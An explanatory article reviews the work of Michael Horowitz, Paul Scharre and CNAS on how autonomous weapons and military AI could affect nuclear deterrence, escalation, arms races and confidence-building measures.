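# Horowitz, Scharre and CNAS on autonomous weapons, AI and nuclear stability

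## Who are the authors, and what do they mean by nuclear stability?

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that a state will strike back if it suffers a nuclear attack. Since the 1960s militaries have automated parts of the systems behind that threat, including the sensors that warn of incoming missiles and the networks that carry launch orders. Progress in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the questions of how much more of this work states could safely hand to machines, and what would happen to deterrence if their non-nuclear forces relied on machines too. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, have written about these questions since the 2010s.

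Horowitz and Scharre treated the nuclear side of the question most fully in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper they wrote with the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green. The three complained of "overheated rhetoric" about AI and war, and gave Elon Musk's warning of a third world war as an example. But they also wrote that whether automation will on balance help or harm nuclear stability "remains to be seen", and that "the potential risks are large".

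### The authors and their work

Horowitz made his name with *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a book on how new ways of fighting spread between states. In 2019 he was a professor of political science and a director of Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs. Scharre was a senior fellow at CNAS and had run its Technology and National Security Program since 2017, according to CNAS (2021). He had earlier worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he played a leading role in writing policy on unmanned and autonomous systems, and had published *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Velez-Green had also worked at CNAS. In 2016 he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the nuclear mission must stay manned, and in 2017 he wrote a CNAS report on the Russian debate about striking first.

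All three have now served in the Pentagon. Horowitz was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from April 2022 to August 2024, according to his University of Pennsylvania CV. He then returned to the university, where he directs Perry World House, and is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Scharre is executive vice president of CNAS, according to his CNAS staff page, *Paul Scharre*. Velez-Green is chief of staff to the under secretary for policy at the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called. He was also the principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to his official department biography, *Alexander Velez-Green*.

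Government service gives Horowitz knowledge that few academics have, and also a stake in some of what he describes. While he was in office, the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to nuclear use. In 2023 it issued the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites the review as a sign that militaries take the danger seriously and the declaration as a start on shared norms.

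The main texts, in order of date, are:

- May 2018: Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, on AI and military strength.
- 2019: Horowitz, *When Speed Kills*, on autonomous weapons, deterrence and the pace of war.
- December 2019: *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, in which Horowitz and colleagues turn to nuclear forces.
- January 2021: Horowitz and Scharre, *AI and International Stability*, a CNAS report on risks and ways to reduce them.
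- 2024: Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of how far people trust AI in national security decisions.
- February 2025: Jacob Stokes and three co-authors, *Averting AI Armageddon*, a CNAS report on nuclear weapons and AI in the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia.
- Spring 2026: *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in which Horowitz returns to the nuclear question on his own.

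The nuclear paper is somewhat older than its date suggests. The authors discussed an early draft at a workshop in January 2018, and Horowitz still listed the paper among his working papers in 2024. The same list includes an entry with almost the same title as the 2026 article, so that text probably also goes back some years. It still relies on a 2017 survey of researchers for the likely pace of AI research.

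### Stability and escalation

Peace between the United States and the Soviet Union arguably depended in part on mutually assured destruction. Each government knew that either side could answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage, because both had second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a nuclear balance is stable only if neither side could use a first attack to "destroy the other's ability to strike back".

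To overturn that balance, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country hides 100 missile launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Since a single warhead can destroy a city, Horowitz and colleagues think that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. This calculation would no longer hold if the attacker could locate all the launchers at once, or cut them all off from their commanders, because their chances of survival would not be independent. That is why better sensors, and better software for reading their data, worry nuclear planners.

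Three terms build on this condition. Strategic stability, the broadest, means that no side feels pressed to start or escalate a war, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Once both superpowers could retaliate, for instance, both relied less on pre-emption in their nuclear war plans. A government may still decide that its core interests leave it no choice but war. First-strike stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns nuclear attack, and it holds when neither side gains by striking first. Two countries that keep all their missiles in a few known silos lack it, since whichever fires first might disarm the other. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to attack first during a confrontation. It can fail even without nuclear weapons, as when two hostile air forces leave their planes in the open near a shared border and each fears losing them on the ground.

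Horowitz defines strategic stability by what states perceive, whereas Schelling wrote about what each side can do. The difference is important for AI because a government that wrongly believes an enemy can use algorithms to find its submarines may put its forces on higher alert. Exaggerated claims about a technology can therefore cause some of the damage that the technology itself would.

Unintended escalation can happen even when the nuclear balance is stable. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, but they say unintended escalation has occurred both before and during wars. It takes two forms, accidental and inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from malfunction or error. For example, a nuclear-armed drone might lose its radio link and stray over a rival's territory. An American RQ-170 surveillance drone came down in Iran in 2011, though it carried no nuclear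 weapon. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a rival's red line. For example, a commander might order a strike on a regional command post without knowing that it also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes escalation between two states. If two nuclear powers were fighting a limited war, an outsider might hack one side's autonomous weapon and use it to attack targets that both sides had so far spared. The victim would have little time to work out who was responsible.

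Confidence-building measures are the usual way to prevent wars that neither side wants. They consist of notification, information sharing and rules of conduct. Horowitz's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies exchanged information and followed set procedures so that neither would misread the other's movements. He thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

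### What counts as an autonomous system

Horowitz and colleagues apply both "automated" and "autonomous" to systems that perform tasks on their own, sometimes under human supervision and sometimes without it for a period. They draw no firm line between the words, although people often use "automated" for a machine that follows fixed steps and "autonomous" for one that has more freedom to choose. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

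A human is "in the loop" when the machine needs a person's approval to act, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Neither arrangement guarantees control, because an operator who has relied on a machine for years may have lost the skill to take over from it, or may never have understood how it works.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, even when there is evidence that the machine is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system had humans in the loop, but its American crews twice shot down a friendly aircraft because they believed false readings from its automated radar.

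A trust gap is the opposite problem, a reluctance to use a machine that performs well. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American controllers who call in air support for ground troops and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, though other military personnel have disputed that this reflects practice in the field.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an accident happened because people trusted a machine too much or because they misunderstood it, and the two problems call for different training. Horowitz cites the 2009 Air France crash as an example of automation bias, in which the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own training. But in the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors had written that the crew had manual control and did not understand how the aircraft's automation would respond. The earlier account is better, because the autopilot had disconnected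 before the crew lost control.

The 2019 paper is narrower than its title suggests, because Horowitz and colleagues mostly use "autonomous system" to mean rule-based software, which follows if-then instructions written by human experts. Airline autopilots, nuclear power plant controls and much of the automation already in nuclear forces work this way. Such software is reliable in predictable settings but often performs badly in new ones, because it has only the rules its makers gave it.

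They judged machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. One reason was that an adversary could craft inputs that a neural network would misidentify with high confidence, and they knew of no remedy. Someone could also tamper with the training data to make a system learn the wrong behaviour, and a system might learn behaviour that its designers never intended. They thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for nuclear operations. Their paper discusses it mainly as a tool for sifting intelligence, as in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video.

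By 2026 Horowitz was writing mainly about machine learning, though still only about algorithms built for specific tasks and not artificial general intelligence. Some of the older conclusions apply to machine learning better than others. People can trust a trained network too much, just as they did the Patriot's radar. But engineers can read a rule-based program to see which situations it fails to cover, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

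### Three routes from automation to nuclear risk

Horowitz and colleagues identify three ways automation could change the risk of nuclear war, and they find possible benefits as well as dangers in each.

The first is automation in nuclear command and early warning. Sensors detect a possible launch, software interprets the signal, officers judge it, leaders decide, and a network carries their orders to the forces. States can automate work at any of these steps. Faster detection would give leaders more time to think, and they would be more confident that their orders will arrive if the network can withstand jamming. But officers may not understand a complex system they depend on, and they may defer to it in a crisis. Having fewer steps before a launch also leaves fewer chances for someone to catch a mistake. The authors expect that states worried about their second-strike capability will be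 the most willing to accept these risks.

The second route is putting nuclear weapons on vehicles without a crew. Ballistic missiles have always flown without one, but a missile leaves its launcher only once, after someone has decided to fire it. An uninhabited bomber or submarine would carry its weapons on patrol and bring them back, with nobody on board to control them physically, so control would depend on a radio link and software. Cutting the link would close one path to hackers, but the vehicle could then no longer be recalled.

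States might want such vehicles for their endurance. Pilots have flown the B-2 bomber for at most about 40 hours without landing, but uninhabited aircraft have stayed up for 80 and could fly for several days with refuelling. Bombers are harder to destroy in a surprise attack when they are in the air than on a runway, so keeping them aloft could make a country more confident that it can retaliate, but could also increase the risk of accidents.

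The third route is through conventional forces, where the authors separate direct from indirect effects. The direct effect is on counterforce, meaning attacks meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Autonomous vehicles and algorithms might help to find mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would make a disarming strike practical, but they think fear of one could still lead a government to adopt pre-delegation, which gives field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

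The indirect effects begin on the conventional battlefield. Forces might come to fight at machine speed, a pace set by algorithms and too fast for human decision-making, so that leaders fear losing before they have had time to think. Autonomous forces might also give one side such a large advantage that its rival increases its nuclear reliance, which is how much it depends on nuclear weapons rather than conventional forces to deter attack or avoid defeat. If the technology spread widely instead, weaker states might close the conventional gap and need nuclear weapons less.

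Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept autonomy more readily in conventional forces than in nuclear ones. Automating conventional forces could therefore disturb the nuclear balance even between countries that leave every nuclear task to humans.

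## Would wars fought at machine speed escalate sooner, and would states race to build the weapons?

Horowitz addressed the conventional side of the problem in *When Speed Kills*, his 2019 article on lethal autonomous weapon systems. These weapons could speed up military operations and reduce human control over choices on the battlefield, according to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary by the research centre GovAI of a talk he gave on the subject. Horowitz asked how these two features would affect arms races, deterrence, crisis stability and escalation during a war.

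Speed matters most in a crisis, because if two forces could destroy each other's weapons within seconds, the side that waited might have little left to fight with. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports that Horowitz thought the speed of autonomous weapons could give states a reason to strike first. But Horowitz thought uncertainty might also hold them back, because a government might doubt that its own weapons would work and could not know what rules the enemy's weapons would follow in response.

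In peacetime, uncertainty could have the opposite effect. Civilian and military AI research overlap, so a government cannot easily tell how far a rival has progressed. It may build autonomous weapons for fear of falling behind, even if its officers distrust them. Arms control is also difficult because negotiators would have to set limits on a technology that nobody fully understands. Horowitz expected little disruption in the short term and was less sure about the long term.

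Giving up human control could in theory strengthen deterrence. Horowitz and colleagues describe a government that warns its enemies that any attack on its homeland defences will automatically trigger nuclear escalation, leaving them no hope that its leaders will back down. Horowitz and colleagues think such a threat would be hard to make credible. Leaders also have a reason not to try, since, as Horowitz notes, they generally want to keep their freedom of action when a conflict escalates.

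### How speed could lead to nuclear use

In a podcast interview, Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz distinguished two levels at which autonomous weapons could speed up a war. At the tactical level, an autonomous aircraft might complete a mission faster than a pilot, but people would still choose the mission and supervise it. At the operational level, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific might let an algorithm run much of a war against a large country, choosing the targets and the sensors and weapons to use against them. Horowitz thinks people worry most about this kind of delegation, because the algorithm replaces a commander's judgment. But in 2019 he and his co-authors pointed out that faster decisions by individual weapons could add up to a faster campaign. A military might therefore end up fighting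 campaigns at machine speed without having decided to.

The nuclear danger comes from how the other side reacts. A government that faces such a force might fear losing the conventional war before it can even tell that it is losing. It might also fear that the enemy will destroy its nuclear weapons, or kill its leaders, before anyone can give a launch order. The enemy need not have nuclear weapons for this fear to arise. Between them, the 2019 paper and Horowitz's 2026 article name five things the government might do:

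- Higher alert: it keeps more weapons ready to fire, which leaves fewer steps between a mistake and a launch.
- Launch on warning: it fires when its sensors report an incoming attack, before anything has landed, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.
- Pre-delegation: field commanders could retaliate even if the capital were gone, but more people would then be able to start a nuclear war.
- Automated launch: software takes over more of the launch process, which saves time but gives people fewer chances to notice an error.
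- Pre-emption: it plans to strike first if it believes an attack is coming.

A government would take these steps to deter a disarming strike or to make sure it could retaliate after one. Horowitz and colleagues warn that the same steps might lead it to use nuclear weapons first.

Sullivan's *NTI Seminar* reports on a talk Horowitz gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning further, but potentially a "large risk" in what conventional autonomy could do to crisis stability. He said that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose a war sooner as well as win one sooner.

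Other weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, also shorten wars. Horowitz thinks AI is different because hurried officers can also hand their judgment to the algorithm. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgments and slow, deliberate ones. Time pressure makes people rely on the quick kind, so they may accept a machine's answer when they most need to question it.

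Machine speed should matter little to a state with a secure second-strike capability. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that such a state can always retaliate, however fast an enemy attacks. It could still have accidents, but it has little reason to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation out of fear of a fast attack. The argument therefore applies mainly to nuclear states that think their arsenals are vulnerable.

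Faster processing could also give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues note that sensors already produce more data than people can read, and that software could turn it into an almost live picture of the enemy's forces. Leaders who can see that no surprise attack is under way have less reason to assume the worst, and a rival that knows it is being watched has less reason to attempt one. But Horowitz and colleagues add that automation that helps when one side has it may do harm when both do. Neither side gains time to think if both use the minutes they save to attack sooner.

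Horowitz raised a further objection to the argument in 2026. War plans that include nuclear weapons often assume that the conventional fighting has gone badly and that leaders have little time, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is a good answer to the fear of losing a war quickly, but a weaker one to the fear of decapitation (a strike that kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces), because somebody must still be alive and able to reach those forces to carry out the plan. Horowitz concedes that his point is less certain where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since a purely conventional attack could then put the nuclear forces at risk.

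Cold War history gives the calmer view some support. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined how new nuclear weapons, precision weapons and means of attacking command networks affected escalation during the Cold War. According to Grauer, she concluded that technology alone rarely gave states a reason to escalate, though it could accelerate pressures that had other political and military causes. Her cases are only partly reassuring, because people still made the decisions in them. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), who introduce the collection that includes Horowitz's latest article, are more worried. They think emerging technologies may create incentives for pre-emption and make leaders less rational in a crisis, although adversaries may also use the same technologies to restore the balance.

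### Accidents, hackers and shared command networks

Reduced human control could widen a war that both governments want to limit. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre give the example of forces ordered to defend their country's territorial claims without starting a war. Soldiers can interpret such an order, and even disregard it when it no longer makes sense. An autonomous system follows its programming, so a commander who sends one into disputed waters must decide in advance how it will respond to events nobody has foreseen.

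Leaders may also be unable to call the system back. One reason to make a vehicle autonomous is to let it keep operating when it loses its radio link, so it might also keep fighting after a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre admit the problem is old. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news had not reached them.

If an autonomous boat fires on a patrol ship, the government that owns the ship has to guess whether a leader ordered the attack, the software did what its designers wanted, or the software failed. Governments already have to guess at intent when a human crew fires, but with a machine it is possible that nobody intended the shot.

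Some states run their conventional and nuclear forces partly through the same command networks, which are where a conventional accident could most directly become a nuclear one. A human commander could hit one of these networks by mistake, and so could an autonomous weapon that recognises an antenna by its shape or signal but has no information about who uses it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous software for cyber operations could likewise "stumble into" a sensitive military network. The victim would see part of its nuclear command stop working during a war, and could easily mistake this for the start of a disarming strike.

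A third party might hack a weapon to cause such an attack. Horowitz and colleagues think this catalytic escalation would be more likely while commanders have little experience of how autonomous systems behave. The hacker would have to break into a military system in wartime and make the attack look deliberate, so this is probably the least likely of the scenarios.

Scharre compares the interaction of rival algorithms to the stock market. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge or jump. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that financial regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. States at war have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any similar mechanism themselves.

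The historical record is milder than these scenarios. Accidents have often raised tensions between countries, but Horowitz and colleagues write that they have not led to escalation. Drones have already been involved in incidents in the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. The CNAS report notes that in most cases people would still decide how to respond to an incident. That safeguard depends on people having time to decide, and machine speed could take that time away.

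American policy does not forbid such weapons. The Pentagon revised its Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, while Horowitz was in office. The revised directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every attack.

### Is there an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected autonomous weapons to proliferate, set off an arms race and make crises less stable. Prominent AI and robotics researchers had warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons. Scharre once used similar language, writing in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that militaries were "racing to build ever more autonomous drones, missiles, and cyberweapons".

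By 2021 Scharre had rejected the term "arms race". He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, for whom an arms race means abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related military research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. For AI alone to raise that budget by 10 per cent, spending on it would have had to grow from $5 billion to about $75 billion in one year.

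So Scharre was clearly right about 2020 on Wallace's definition. But that definition measures total military spending, and few single technologies are expensive enough to change the total much. Software is cheap compared with battleships or missiles, so two countries could compete fiercely over it with little effect on their budgets. The estimate also covers only one country in one year, so it cannot settle whether the United States and China are racing in 2026.

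Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, raised this problem in 2016 when he asked what the United States would do if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. If each side automates to keep up with the other, both may lose some control without gaining an advantage. Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. His view here is close to Altmann and Sauer's, and much of the dispute is about what to call the competition.

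He also fears that states will cut corners in testing because they think they are in a race. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, shows how this can happen even without a close rival. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. Militaries also tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Accidents accounted for nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

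Horowitz puts more trust in military caution. He argues that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. The Osprey suggests that militaries can set caution aside to meet a deadline. Horowitz accepts that there could be an especially dangerous period, when militaries are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it before researchers have made it safe. Faster progress could shorten that period by making algorithms more reliable, and very slow progress might prevent it, because militaries would see that the systems were not ready.

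An arms race might not favour attackers permanently. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled competition in cyber weapons and found, as Grauer reports, that investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The same could happen with drone swarms. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, examined four technologies, including autonomous weapons, and concluded that some uses may strengthen defence or ease the security dilemma. This is more likely if the technology spreads widely and states agree to limit what the weapons can do, not just their number. Such limits are hard to verify when the important capabilities are in the software.

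### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS report lists confidence-building measures as ideas for study, not recommendations. Some are simple, such as talks between academics or between militaries, or markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain disputed areas. To discourage hasty deployment, they could publish how they test military AI or agree on common standards. But a rival that learns to test its weapons properly will have better weapons, so a government would have to decide whether it fears an enemy's reliable systems more than its unreliable ones.

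The most developed idea is an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1967 and signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave ships a way to signal that submarines were present, and provided for regular consultation. A modern version would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and open a hotline for incidents.

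Such rules would avoid one of the main obstacles to arms control for software, which is that countries can't see a rival's code from outside. The rules would instead cover behavior that others can observe, such as whether a drone keeps its distance. Horowitz and Scharre would like them to be as self-enforcing as possible. For example, if every country's autonomous systems fired only when fired upon, nobody would have to fear that they would start a fight, and anyone who shot at one would expect it to fire back.

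The authors also describe how rules of this kind can fail. European states had long followed prize law, which governed how warships and privateers could treat other vessels. In the First World War, submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against shooting first could also fail if *When Speed Kills* is right that speed may reward whoever attacks first. Such a rule would probably work best in peacetime encounters, where both sides want to avoid a fight.

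Experience with similar agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite a series of such agreements. However, both sides mostly kept to agreements not to use firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced deaths.

The autonomous incidents agreement is still a proposal. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Horowitz repeated the idea in 2026 and suggested building on the two countries' existing dialogue about incidents at sea. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026).

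States have made more progress on general principles. The Political Declaration of 2023 resembles the code of conduct that Horowitz and Scharre discussed in 2021. It is not legally binding, and China and Russia did not join when states began to endorse it. Horowitz and Scharre had also warned in 2021 that a broad code could take momentum away from more specific agreements. The declaration sets no procedure for encounters between two navies' autonomous vessels.

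## Would stronger conventional forces make rivals rely more on nuclear weapons?

Even if rival navies agreed on how their drones should behave at sea, one could still build a much stronger force than the other. Horowitz and colleagues predicted that the weaker side would rely more on nuclear weapons if its rival took a large lead, and less if the technology spread and narrowed the gap.

### Two opposite predictions

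In the first prediction, swarms of autonomous vehicles move faster and coordinate better than forces run by people, and they give one side a decisive advantage in Europe or Asia. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose a conventional war could accept defeat, but it could also threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use a few, to make its enemy stop.

In the 1950s the Warsaw Pact had larger armies than NATO, and President Eisenhower's doctrine of massive retaliation relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. If a major war looked imminent, the United States planned to destroy the Soviet nuclear bomber force first. Russia now has the weaker conventional forces, and some analysts fear that it would escalate early for similar reasons. Pakistan has indicated that it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war it was losing. Horowitz and colleagues are less sure about China,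 which they say "may be considering" a similar doctrine. They also quote two Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems could one day match the battlefield effect of nuclear weapons.

These cases show that conventionally weak states often turn to nuclear weapons, but not that autonomy will make states weak. Eisenhower's problem was the number of Soviet soldiers. For the prediction to come true, the lead must also last long enough that the weaker state gives up on closing it by conventional means, and that state must believe that a limited nuclear strike would end the war rather than provoke a larger one. This last premise is the most doubtful, although a desperate government might act on it anyway. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), expected deterring nuclear use during conventional wars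 to become much harder than most analysts believed.

The second prediction is that weaker militaries would gain on the richest ones, because companies drive most progress in AI and robotics, and robotic technology has so far spread quickly. A country that cannot build a stealth aircraft or a fighter engine may still be able to build good drones. The richest militaries would keep the best systems, but a government that can stop an invasion with conventional weapons has less need to threaten nuclear war.

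However, a narrower conventional gap reassures only the state that was behind. Its rival loses an advantage and, if it also has nuclear weapons, may start to rely on them more. Horowitz and colleagues claim only that "some nuclear powers" would reduce their reliance.

### How fast does military AI spread?

Which of the two predictions is right depends largely on how long a country can keep its lead. Horowitz had addressed that question a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to a general-purpose technology such as electricity and asked whether its most important military uses would come from commercial products or from research that only militaries do.

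Nineteenth-century armies used railways to move troops, but businesses wanted them for freight and built them everywhere, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market and are expensive and complex, so few countries have managed to copy them.

Some military AI has close civilian equivalents, as the railway did. Software that labels holiday photographs does much the same job as software that searches drone video, and a trained algorithm is cheap to run. But an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian counterpart. Military software also needs protection against jamming and hacking, and the computing power for advanced systems might be too expensive for all but the richest countries. In that case, the United States, China and Russia would gain a lead over everyone else, though any of the three could still fall behind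 the other two. Horowitz did not say which outcome was more likely.

He also argued that how armed forces use a technology matters more than who has it. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany combined them in a new way and won the Battle of France. This complicates the second prediction, because even if AI spread to every army, those that reorganised around it could still be far ahead of the rest.

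Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI might "bring quantity back into the equation", after decades in which militaries had bought fewer and better weapons. He developed the idea in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Battles of Precise Mass", which argued that cheap guided weapons now give armed forces both accuracy and large numbers. The war in Ukraine supports this argument. Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a much larger army, and in June 2025 it smuggled more than a hundred of them into Russia on trucks and used them to attack the bases of Russia's long-range bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons.

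So cheap precision weapons have helped a weaker state, as the second prediction requires, but their effect on nuclear reliance is less encouraging. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its case cannot show whether a weaker state would rely on them less. Russia widened its published conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, adding a mass attack by aircraft, missiles or drones that crosses its border. Drones cannot explain that change alone, because Russia was also reacting to Western missiles and Western support for Ukraine, and Russia did not answer the attack on its bombers with nuclear weapons. Pakistan would be a better test, since it has nuclear weapons and weaker conventional forces than India. The two countries used drones against each other on a large scale during a four-day conflict in May 2025, but one short conflict cannot show whether Pakistan now needs its nuclear weapons less.

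### Can AI find hidden missiles?

A more direct fear is that conventional forces and better software will expose the nuclear weapons themselves to attack. Lieber and Press made this argument in 2017 in the journal *International Security*, and summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos), hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press argued that missiles had become accurate enough to destroy hardened weapons, that better sensors were making hidden ones easier to find, and that arms reductions had left fewer targets to destroy.

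By their figures, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Suppose an attacker aims two of the 2017 warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. On average two silos survive, and the chance that none survives is about 13 per cent. With three warheads per silo, the chance that none survives rises to about 82 per cent. In the past, attackers could not simply add warheads, because one that missed could explode and destroy the next one on its way in. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accurate weapons largely remove this problem.

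A state that fears such an attack will put its missiles on trucks or submarines, so the dispute is mostly about whether an enemy can find them. Lieber and Press point out that the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster.

Horowitz and colleagues reply that this assumes the attacker's sensors and data links all work. They might in a surprise attack in peacetime, but this is less likely well into a war, because both sides will have been jamming and destroying each other's sensors. Lieber and Press assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones watching from a distance between passes. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres in that time, so the attacker would depend heavily on the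 drones. It would also have to follow every launcher in the country at once, despite decoys and camouflage. In his 2026 article, Horowitz adds that the attacker must then send each position to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved again by the time the weapon arrives.

The reply works better for some countries than for others. Lieber and Press based their road analysis on North Korea, and Ludvik notes that a footnote of theirs concedes it does not apply to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Lieber and Press also expect the strongest states to keep forces that can survive, while weaker ones struggle to do so. The two sides therefore disagree less about Russia than they first appear to, and the danger is greatest for a small country with few launchers and roads.

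Historical evidence supports both sides. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, found that the United States had tracked submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most analysts realised, both during and after the Cold War. According to Lieber and Press, it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for parts of the Cold War. But Ludvik finds that no great power has ever carried out a disarming strike on a small nuclear state, even in crises when it might have succeeded. Fear of a conventional war was one of the main reasons. If autonomous forces made such a war easier to win, that fear would restrain great powers less.

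### Hunting a submarine

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Some writers expect that large numbers of cheap underwater drones will make the ocean "transparent". Horowitz and colleagues think this unlikely, because the hunter has to complete a chain of steps and each has its own obstacles:

1. Detect: a small, cheap drone has room only for short-range sensors, so covering even a small area of ocean takes a great many of them. Batteries run down, and gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine.
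2. Classify: the hunter must be confident that a contact really is a missile submarine, while the other side uses decoys and false signals.
3. Localise: the drones have to keep track of the submarine and tell others where it is. Messages under water travel only short distances and carry little data. Relays on the surface or in the air reach further, but the enemy can jam them.
4. Engage: an armed ship, aircraft or submarine has to come within range before the target slips away. Arming the drones would save time, but someone would still have to coordinate them.

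The whole process can take hours or days. To disarm a country, the hunter also has to finish it for every submarine at nearly the same time, or the surviving crews will know that an attack is under way.

The difficulties multiply with each step and each submarine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four steps works 90 per cent of the time and that all the steps are independent. The chance of destroying one submarine is then 0.9 to the power of 4, or about 66 per cent, and the chance of destroying four is 0.66 to the power of 4, or about 19 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all four, the hunter would need each step to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

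As with hidden launchers, this calculation assumes that the chances are independent. One new sensor that worked against a whole class of submarines would raise the chance of destroying all four from 19 per cent towards 66 per cent. The example also assumes that all four are at sea. Britain has four missile submarines but normally keeps only one on patrol. Those in port are much easier to hit, so the hunter may need to complete the chain only once.

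Even so, an attacker with a 66 per cent chance of success has a one in three chance of suffering nuclear retaliation. Optimists about deterrence think that even a small chance of retaliation has a large deterrent effect, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

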